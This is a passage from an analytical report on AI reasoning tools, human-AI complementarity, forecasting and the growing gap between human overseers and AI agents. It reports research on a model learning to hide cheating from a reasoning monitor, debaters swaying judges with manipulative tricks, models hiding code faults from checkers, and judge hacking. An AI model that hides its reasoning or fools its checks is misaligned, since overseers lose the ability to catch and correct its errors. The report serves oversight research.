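In 2022 Ought thought process-based systems were ahead, because most software used little machine learning, and only for small, understandable steps. Process-based training also had some early success inside a frontier laboratory. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared a model trained to judge each step of a mathematical solution with one trained to judge solutions by their final answers. When each model picked the best of many attempts at a problem, the one trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the other.

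Sixteen months later OpenAI released o1, and laboratories turned to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and reported that it had tried rewarding individual reasoning steps but abandoned the approach. It found that steps were hard to define and judge, and that when a trained model judged them, the model being trained could score well without reasoning well. Rewarding final answers required only the correct answer to each problem, while the OpenAI study had used about 800,000 human labels on individual steps.

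This history counts against the idea that whichever approach comes first is hard to leave, since developers abandoned process within a couple of years despite its early lead. It fits Ought's version better, in which developers are drawn more strongly to outcomes than to process. But it is weak evidence of lock-in, because laboratories may keep training on outcomes because that keeps working. A better test would be whether laboratories would switch to training on process if a model trained that way performed as well as its rivals. If they refused because they had built their software and habits around outcomes, Ought would be right about lock-in.

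Reasoning models trained on outcomes also write out their working, which people can inspect. Rewarding or penalising that working directly can backfire. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat, and the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. This suggests that the simplest form of process supervision is risky, but it doesn't refute the proposal from Ought, which wanted separate components with limited hidden knowledge.

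OpenAI now devotes about 28 pages of Astra's system card to whether people can monitor the model's reasoning and behaviour, so the idea that reasoning should be open to inspection has some influence inside the laboratory. Even so, *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges Astra's written reasoning has become harder to monitor.

Product makers can still require visible steps outside the model, as Elicit does with its editable reports. Forethought suggests that users could help a safer approach to AI by asking for features that approach provides easily, such as a record of where each claim came from. It also warns that rich companies often develop the dominant approach, which makes it expensive to support a rival, and that supporting one could speed up AI in general more than work on a single application would.

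### Tools as demonstrations

In an essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden argues that a forecasting tool that works convincingly well could lead laboratories and governments to invest in better ones, demand more openness about how AI reaches its conclusions and think earlier about rules for AI advice. The tool could have this effect even if a better-funded company made it obsolete a year later, because people would already have seen what to prepare for.

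Finnveden is only moderately convinced by this argument. People may judge AI by how clever the latest model seems overall, and pay little attention to a demonstration in one field. Human forecasting tournaments have also changed few institutions, despite their good records. Finnveden expects AI forecasting to spread more easily because AI developers already measure performance in numbers, and because AI may eventually outperform existing experts by too much for institutions to ignore.

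The best-documented example comes from law. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, built a test of 120 private tasks in 24 areas of legal practice, and Artificial Analysis now runs a version of it on AI models. Work that meets every other criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. A product company thus helped set a public standard that laboratories can compete on and that is stricter than ordinary accuracy scores. This is more influence than Harvey could expect from its payments alone. But the test scores AI agents that produce finished legal work, so a laboratory that trains for it will be improving agents.

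Links to sources are a plausible example of products changing what ordinary users expect. Perplexity, a search company, began offering answers with numbered citations in December 2022, and OpenAI added a search feature with links to ChatGPT in October 2024. Perplexity's popularity may well have encouraged OpenAI to add the feature, but OpenAI already had the idea, since it had built WebGPT to cite references in 2021.

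A comparable example in government is harder to find. Finnveden expects officials to be slow to work with and suggests improving the tools elsewhere first. He would also like AI companies to start their own forecasting projects, or at least advise outside ones, so that company leaders see the results early. If a ministry tried a forecasting tool and then required every AI supplier to publish a calibration record, that would be good evidence that demonstrations work. If it only bought more AI, the tool would have increased demand without changing what laboratories build.

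## Whether the tools improve human decisions

A forecasting tool could impress a ministry without improving any of its decisions. To test for an improvement, researchers can compare people who use the tool with people working alone, with the AI working alone, or with whichever of those two does better. If the tool's users beat unaided people, the tool helps. If they also beat the AI working alone, the human contribution improves the result too.

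*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment with several tasks. In each, people saw a case with an AI's prediction and then gave their own answer. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People alone were right 55% of the time on the reviews and 81% on the birds. In a medical trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors.

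| Task | People with AI against people alone | Against the AI alone | Against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 14 points better | 4 points worse | 4 points worse |
| Bird pictures | 9 points better | 17 points better | 9 points better |
| Medical cases | 2 points better (not statistically significant) | About 14 points worse | About 14 points worse |

The people judging hotel reviews would have done better by copying the AI every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than an AI at a task are bad at telling when it is wrong, while people who are better know when to overrule it.

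### Averages over many experiments

The 2024 analysis pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, most of which used AI older than today's chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI, and collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Both analyses express results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, to combine different tasks into one estimate.

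| Analysis | People with AI against people alone | Against the better of people or AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| October 2026, generative AI | +0.53 | −0.35 |

A g of 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it, if scores are normally distributed. This is good evidence that the tools help people. The evidence that people improve on what the AI does alone is much weaker, and the result depends on which is better at the task. In the 2024 analysis, people working with AI outperformed people alone by a g of 0.46 on tasks where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by a g of 0.54 on tasks where the AI was better. As AI improves, it will be better than people at more tasks.

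Only 171 of the 1,955 newer comparisons, about 9%, tested the AI alone. Removing the outliers shrinks the −0.35 to −0.20. Reported benefits to people were larger in small experiments than in big ones, perhaps because small studies with disappointing results tend to go unpublished. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

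The losses may come partly from how researchers set up the work. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. In the newer data, some division of labour is associated with better results on both measures, though the studies that divided the work may differ in other ways.

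*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested dividing fact-checking between an AI and human raters. The AI settled the cases where it was confident, and a majority vote of the raters settled the rest. This approach was 89.3% accurate, better than either people or the AI alone. Showing the raters the evidence the AI had found raised accuracy to 91.3%. Most other kinds of help, such as showing them the AI's verdict, did not make the raters more accurate.

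### Forecasting with an assistant

In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues ran the largest forecasting trial covered here, reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024). They gave 991 people six questions, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea that December. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record. Another could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. The control group had a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts, so the trial had no group without a chatbot.

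Average error was 24% lower with the good assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the biased one. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, had a large effect on this result. Without it, the reductions were 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the biased one.

Surprisingly, even the deliberately biased assistant helped. When asked directly how many commercial flights would be in operation on December 31, it overestimated by 46%, while the good assistant was off by less than 4%. Yet people with the biased assistant had a smaller average error on that question than people with the good one, which suggests that they weren't simply copying it. Perhaps any capable model gets people to think harder or gives them useful background. The trial did not score the AI's own forecasts in the same way as people's, so we can't tell whether people improved on them.

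*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a small pilot that made all three comparisons. Teams of three in Berkeley, California, discussed questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and each member then entered a forecast. Some teams had access to one of four AI models, and others had no AI. Afterwards, Ming sorted the people who had AI by how they had used it. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 25.

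| Forecaster | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| AI alone (four models) | | 5.5 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they already had | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who went back and forth with the AI, challenging their own reasoning | 9 | 3.8 |
| Polymarket's price | | 3.5 |

People who had AI averaged about 13.6 (lower is better), hardly better than people without it and far worse than the AI alone. The nine who reasoned with the AI did better than all four models, the best of which scored 4.6. But they did not beat the market, and anyone who could look up the market price could have scored 3.5 by copying it. Nine people grouped after the fact are also too few to conclude much from, and Ming calls the study preliminary.

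A better forecast may not lead to a better decision. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites a study of a bakery that used AI to predict the next day's sales. Its forecasts became more accurate and it wasted less, but it also sold less. A bakery that bakes only what it expects to sell will presumably run out more often.

### Groups that share an assistant

Groups often forecast better than their members because individual errors partly cancel out. If everyone consults the same AI, they may all make the same error, which would remove that advantage. Schoenegger and colleagues predicted this effect but found no consistent sign of it. Their participants had separate conversations about six questions on one day, so the trial is weak evidence about an organisation whose staff rely on one assistant for years.

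AI can also help a group to agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), an AI mediator read participants' opinions on a political question, drafted a group statement and revised it after they criticised it. Across a series of experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views often moved closer together. The comparison with human mediators measured only how well people liked the statements. Because a group can agree on a mistake, and political questions often have no correct answer to score against, the experiments can't show that the groups reached wiser conclusions.

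### Overreliance, checking and loss of skill

In Ming's pilot, people who mostly adopted the AI's answer gave up much of their own thinking and were still less accurate than the AI alone. They scored 10.4, while the AI averaged 5.5 (lower is better).

The people who checked a guess against the AI did worse than people with no AI, and worse than if they had answered 50% every time. According to Ming, they used the model to reinforce what they already believed. This raises a concern for designers who want users to record their own view before seeing the AI's, because users may then defend the view they recorded. But it doesn't show that recording a view first is harmful, since these people chose to work that way and may have been weaker forecasters to begin with.

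Ming also tried a model that asked questions and withheld answers. This protected people's own reasoning, but those inclined to copy could no longer do so, and their score fell back to 14.9, about the same as for people without AI. Users rated their satisfaction at 1 to 2 out of 10.

People can also perform better with a tool but worse once it is taken away. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Those with a plain GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the drop in exam scores. These students were learning a skill for the first time, so the result may not apply to experts.

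*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland. They found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced an AI that highlights growths, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the AI afterwards. The doctors weren't assigned at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. But the drop was large for such experienced doctors, and it came within months.

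None of this appears in the pooled averages, because Vaccaro and colleagues did not measure learning or retention of skill. An organisation that adopts a tool because of a g of 0.53 may get that benefit but weaken its staff's ability to work unaided. Whether the benefit is worth that loss depends on how often staff will have to work without the tool or judge whether it is wrong.

An assistant may also change which problems people choose to work on. Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, models scientists whose findings are worth more when an AI can fill the gaps between them. For example, an AI given a drug's effects at 10 mg and 50 mg can predict them at 30 mg but not at 100 mg. In the model, scientists ignore a weak AI, choose less ambitious questions to suit a moderately good one, and become more ambitious with a very good one. Gans considers the less ambitious choices efficient because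 they make the best use of the AI available. The model is theoretical and leaves out the possibility that scientists lose skills or misjudge what the AI can do.

### Persuasion by the same models

A model that can explain the evidence for a policy can also argue for the policy regardless of the evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems persuaded people more reliably than world championship debaters and professional canvassers did, even when the experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. The AI systems were also more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

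The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human reply speed and message length. This is a concern for makers of reasoning tools, because users also want a research assistant to supply plenty of relevant information quickly. Because these experiments measured persuasion, a change of mind counted as a success whether it was an improvement or a mistake.

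People also talk to a reasoning tool in text, and they ask it directly about the question they have to decide. A biased research assistant could therefore make some of their decisions worse, especially if they trust it to be neutral.

### When the AI alone matches the expert

Shortly before Schoenegger and colleagues ran their trial, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than uninformed guessing in a forecasting tournament. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI had for the first time won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines.

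Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bot team trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. The last gap is a statistical tie, though four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives similar results. On its scale, answering 50% to everything scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best AI 68.8 and an ordinary person 62.8 (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). But the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's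 *Not So Fast* objects that AI is being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is reasonable, and the Institute itself says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The Metaculus result doesn't have this problem, because people and bots answered the same questions.

An assistant at this level is more useful than ever to an ordinary person, who would gain about 6 points on ForecastBench by adopting its forecasts. Experts have more to gain from combining their forecasts with the AI's. Suppose an expert and an AI make independent errors, each with an average squared error of 1. The average of their two forecasts has a squared error of 0.5. If a better AI cuts its own error to 0.1, the simple average has an error of 0.275, nearly three times the AI's, so an expert who doesn't notice the improvement and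 keeps averaging equally makes the forecast worse. The best combination gives the expert a weight of only 9% and has an error just 9% lower than the AI's. The expert's forecast therefore helps most when the two are about equally accurate, and helps less as the AI becomes more accurate than the expert.

Real errors are less independent than this. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If the Metaculus professionals do too, the summer's tie was between AI-assisted experts and AI systems working on their own.

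*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialists think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. Those are the forecasts a government needs most. Both people and AI have done badly at predicting AI itself. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it solved one in November.

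Some human work may shift from making forecasts to building and evaluating the bots that make them. *Programming Prescience* (2026), a study of people who build forecasting bots, suggests that this could become a significant human task. People who do this still exercise judgement, but more about the bots than about the events being forecast.

Harford points out that people also learn from making a forecast. Scenario planning brings experts and decision makers together to think through what might happen, and taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised. An official who reads "30%" from a machine gets neither benefit. In AI's favour, de Neufville argues that officials need to know why something is likely and what would change it, and that an AI can answer such questions at once, while a panel of human forecasters is often too slow and expensive to consult.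 On this view, the role of AI assistance would shift from helping people make forecasts to helping them use forecasts. None of the trials above tested whether AI helps people use forecasts.

### Who gains

A tool that improves everyone's judgement may leave their relative positions unchanged. Suppose a regulator and a company it supervises each judge 60% of difficult cases correctly, and the same assistant raises both to 75%. The regulator is no more likely to win a dispute with the company, but each makes 15 fewer mistakes per hundred difficult cases, which helps everybody if the mistakes are accidents that both want to avoid. The case for such tools is therefore stronger when the problem is misunderstanding than when it is a conflict of interest. If the company adopts the assistant a year before the regulator can get approval to buy it, the regulator is worse off in the meantime.

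Careful people might gain more than others from the same tool. In Ming's pilot, the nine people who reasoned with the AI scored higher than other AI users on intellectual humility, curiosity and seeing other people's perspectives. If that result held up in a larger trial, it would support Ought's hope that growing AI ability could favour thoughtful uses. General cognitive ability did not predict who forecast well with AI, so the most intelligent users would not necessarily gain the most.

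But careless users, who mostly adopted the AI's answer, also beat people without AI by about 4 points. As the AI's forecasts improve, copying them will become more accurate, and thoughtful users will have less to add. A careless company could then forecast almost as well as a careful one and still ignore what the forecast implies for anyone else.

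## Keeping human overseers capable relative to AI

People who check the work of AI can get better at it and still fall behind. Suppose a team of reviewers finds 40 of the 50 serious errors that a company's agents make this year. Next year the agents do far more work and make 200 serious errors, and the team finds 80. The team now catches twice as many errors, but the number it misses has risen from 10 to 120.

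On this view, augmentation should aim to narrow the gap between overseers and the AI they check, since raising human ability alone may not be enough. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Better tools don't necessarily close this gap, because a company may skip oversight to save time or money. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to treat the needs of human overseers as being as important as agents' capability.

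### A simple model of the gap

Let G be agent capability, as before, and let H now mean only how well people with tools can check an agent's work. Better general models also improve the tools, so H depends on G:

H = k × G^e

Here k is the quality of the tool, and e measures how much of each improvement in general models reaches the overseer. Dividing H by G gives H/G = k × G^(e − 1). If e is 1, overseers keep pace with the models. If e is between 0 and 1, each better model raises H but lowers H/G.

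Suppose G doubles and e is 0.5 (both numbers are invented). H rises by 41%, because the square root of 2 is about 1.41, so H/G falls to about 71% of its original value (1.41/2). A tool that is 20% better brings the ratio back only to about 85% of its original value (0.71 × 1.2). The table shows how strongly these results depend on e.

| e | Rise in H when G doubles | H/G after one doubling | H/G after three doublings | Tool improvement needed at each doubling to keep H/G steady |
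|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% | 57% | 19% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 71% | 35% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 87% | 66% | 15% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | none |

A product can therefore pass the differential test while overseers as a group fall behind. If e is 0.5, a product that makes the tool 20% better would have to raise G by 44% to cancel its own benefit, and no literature assistant raises G by nearly that much. The ratio still falls because the rest of the industry keeps raising G.

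Researchers could measure e by having people review the work of several generations of agents. The reviewers would use the same scaffolding each time, running on a model of the same generation as the agent. Suppose the longest task that agents complete reliably grows from one hour to four, while the longest task in which people can reliably find the errors grows from two hours to four. G has quadrupled and H has doubled, so e is 0.5. The value of e probably differs between kinds of work. The experiments below measure parts of the relationship between G and H.

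### Critics, suggestions and missed errors

An AI critic is a model that developers train to find faults in another model's work. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises a trial by McAleese and colleagues (2024), in which critics caught more bugs in AI-written code than unaided people did. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, but a person working with a critic did so less often than a critic working alone.

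Tools that suggest answers have done worse. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and recognising unsafe plans by agents. Three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. Unaided committees were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. The committees and Claude made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78% of the time.

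With one kind of help, people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet. With another, Google's Gemini split the task into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| Committee accuracy | Unaided | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Items Sonnet got wrong (candidate answers) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Items Gemini got wrong (split tasks) | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| All items (candidate answers) | 62.5% | 61.7% |
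| All items (split tasks) | 62.5% | 64.5% |

Sonnet makes about 347 mistakes per thousand items. Unaided committees would correct 127 of them, while committees given candidate answers would correct only about 71. Overall accuracy hardly changed because people with candidate answers did better on the items Sonnet got right, but an overseer's job is to catch the ones it got wrong. The participants were online workers, not specialists, and the study wasn't designed to prove that the candidate answers caused the drop in corrections.

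How the help is designed seems to matter a lot. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 61% of participants who saw the AI's suggested answers adopted them even when they were wrong. Splitting the task avoided this because people answered their parts without seeing the model's answers. In the later study by Shi and colleagues, the model filled in 96% of the parts on one set of questions, so people were again mostly reviewing its answers.

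Experts also miss many AI errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They also changed their own ratings about as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%), so noticing a problem didn't always lead them to act on it.

Shi and colleagues conclude that help must make errors easier to detect while preserving the corrections people would have made without it. As the gap between AI and human abilities grows, this may require evidence, tests or small pieces of work that people can check even when they couldn't have produced the whole answer. A literature assistant that shows the passage behind each claim fits this description better than one that only gives a verdict.

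### Debate and the size of the gap

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Proponents hope that a judge can follow an argument they couldn't have constructed, because each side has a reason to expose the other's errors.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI debate helps people correct their judgments, in experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but guessing would have scored 50%, so people still made a lot of mistakes. A weighted vote among several people did better, at 65.3%. A single AI adviser, which argued for whichever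 answer it had been assigned, produced no improvement.

The results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports more favourable results for debate when a weak AI judge scores a stronger model's answers.

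Skilled debaters can also exploit the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, padding, fallacies or an early framing of the case to sway the reader. These tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI judge.

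*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring e. It gives each model separate Elo ratings for general ability, checking, and getting past the checker. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. In debate, judges' ratings rose with general ability while debaters' stayed flat. In a code-review game where one model hid a fault in a program and another looked for it, the hiding side's rating rose steeply with general ability, while the checker's hardly rose.

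Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, the slope of each line works like an exponent. Dividing the checker's slope by its opponent's gives a rough equivalent of e, which would be above 1 for debate and well below 1 for code review. Neither value can safely be applied to human overseers, because every player was an AI model. The debaters' line was flat partly because they were arguing against each other. In the code game, stronger models hid faults no better than weaker ones did, but they more often produced a fault that worked.

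Engels and colleagues also projected how well oversight would work if the overseen model were 400 points stronger in general ability than the overseer. Even with the best number of intermediate models checking one another in turn, judges would succeed in 51.7% of debates, barely better than a coin toss, and checkers in 10% of code reviews. Oversight was generally less successful when the gap was larger.

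One experiment challenges the idea that the gap between overseer and AI is what matters. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models to get AI judges to accept their answers to school mathematics problems. How badly a judge was eventually fooled depended mostly on its own skill at telling right answers from wrong ones. In two planned comparisons, the judge with the bigger lead over the model it was judging was fooled sooner. With only 12 pairings, Wang couldn't formally separate the effect of a judge's skill from the effect of its lead. Nearly all the judges were also at least as strong as the models they judged, so the experiment provides little evidence about overseers who are weaker than the AI. But it is a reason to value a higher H even while H/G falls.

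### Reviewing more work with the same people

Outside the laboratory, overseers also have to cope with the amount of work AI produces. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double each engineer's output of code changes with AI. When the company reached that goal ten months later, its total volume of changes had grown to 3.1 times the early-2025 level. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each handled about twice as many changes.

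| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 changes at the start there were 310 at the end, so the number with a commented human review rose from 39 to about 65. If commented reviews measured H and the volume of changes measured G, H would have grown by 67% and G by 210%, which gives an e of about 0.45. This is only an illustration, because volume isn't capability and a comment can be useless. The growth in commented reviews came mostly from adding reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

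The share of changes that reversed earlier ones declined slightly, so quality did not visibly suffer. AI review may have made up for the missing human attention. But He and colleagues caution that the share of reversed changes does not capture some defects and hard-to-maintain code. The company gave its developers unlimited AI budgets, so its experience may not be typical. But other developers report a similar burden. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84.3% of frequent AI users said the tools had not reduced the time they spent on code review.

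In some fields, the overseer's own accuracy is already the problem. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics, with answers supplied by experts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of under $3. The graders had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions and concluded that Astra had been right each time.

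An overseer who trusted the answer key would have penalised correct work and, in training, taught the model to repeat the experts' mistakes. But the experts could recognise their errors once the disagreement led them to look again. People can therefore still check some work that AI does better than they do, if they know where to look. Disagreements between the expert and the model can help them find errors, but not errors that both make. Such shared errors are possible here because some of the experts had used AI to help solve their problems.

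### The cyborg period

One argument for building these tools now is that human-AI teams may outperform both people and AI for only a limited time. In this account, a field passes through three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, people and AI have different strengths, and a team beats either alone. In the AI period, a person adds nothing or makes the result worse. Chess and go have already reached the AI period. Theoretical physics may be between periods. Astra can do most well-defined calculations by itself, but Chandra and colleagues report that experts are still needed to choose interesting problems and set the direction.

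The cyborg period could be decisive because people will be more capable than ever, will understand advanced AI better than before, and will still control what happens. They will probably make the main decisions about deploying powerful AI during this period, and may be unable to reverse them later. As with differential development, the order of advances also matters. People will be better prepared if human-AI teams speed up safety research or negotiations between governments before AI automates its own development.

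However, the cyborg period may be short, and some fields may skip it. Forecasting bots, for example, took little more than a year to match a team of professionals. If the period lasts 24 months, and a tool takes 18 months to build and win users' trust, the tool will be useful for only six. Finishing it in 12 months would double that time, so a short period is also a reason to start early. Teams can prepare by practising in fields where AI is already strong, because good workflows and interfaces take time to develop. But if the period lasts only six months, a project that starts when the period does will probably finish too late.

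Shi and colleagues' results raise a separate doubt about whether people know how to use the period at all, because none of the selection methods they tested reliably captured the advantage a team could have had. Choosing perfectly between the committee and Sonnet would have been almost 13 points more accurate than using Sonnet alone. But across 260 combinations of tasks, helpers and confidence measures, even the best selection rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model.

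### Shared models and shared blind spots

A tool that runs on a frontier model improves with each release, which keeps e higher than if the tool stayed on an old model. But if the agent runs on the same model, the tool may overlook the errors the agent makes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that two models accept a false claim, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The chance that both accept it is

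p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, 1% of false claims get past both. In one test, the correlation between models' errors averaged 0.36 within the same family and 0.26 across different families. At a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% of false claims get past both models, and at 0.26, 3.3% do. Halving both error rates while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces the share to 2%. In this example, greater accuracy helps more than using a checker from another family.

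Their measurements on 15 open-weight models support the same conclusion. Pairing models from different families reduced shared errors by less than a percentage point with one method and slightly increased them with another. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. However, the models judged fixed statements, and errors may overlap more when one model reviews another's writing.

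The correlation between the agent's errors and the checker's seems to rise as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same for more accurate models and for models from the same developer. Suppose a new release cuts both error rates from 10% to 5% but raises the correlation from 0.36 to 0.6. Shared errors fall from 4.2% of false claims to 3.1%, but the checker now misses 62% of the agent's errors instead of 42%. On a fixed set of tasks, the overseer is better off because fewer errors get through. But if people respond by giving agents harder and more important work, the remaining errors may do more damage.

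A checker can be useful even when it runs on the same model as the agent it checks. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models asked to review their own insecure code recognised the problem in 70 of 89 cases, so they often had the knowledge to avoid the flaw but didn't use it while writing. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) suggests that a second review helps only if the code's author hasn't already done the same checks. As agents check more of their own work, a tool on the same model may add less.

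A different model can find some of the errors the first one misses. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. One review by the model that wrote the pieces and one by another company's model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the outside model's skill may have mattered more than its independence. A cheap outside model did no better than the original.

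People are still a more independent check than a second model. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided people's errors correlated with AI errors at 0.41, while Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlated with each other at 0.60. Overseers lose some of that independence if they read the AI's answer first. A reasoning tool running on the newest model would therefore help overseers most by finding evidence and running tests, and least by telling them whether the agent is right.
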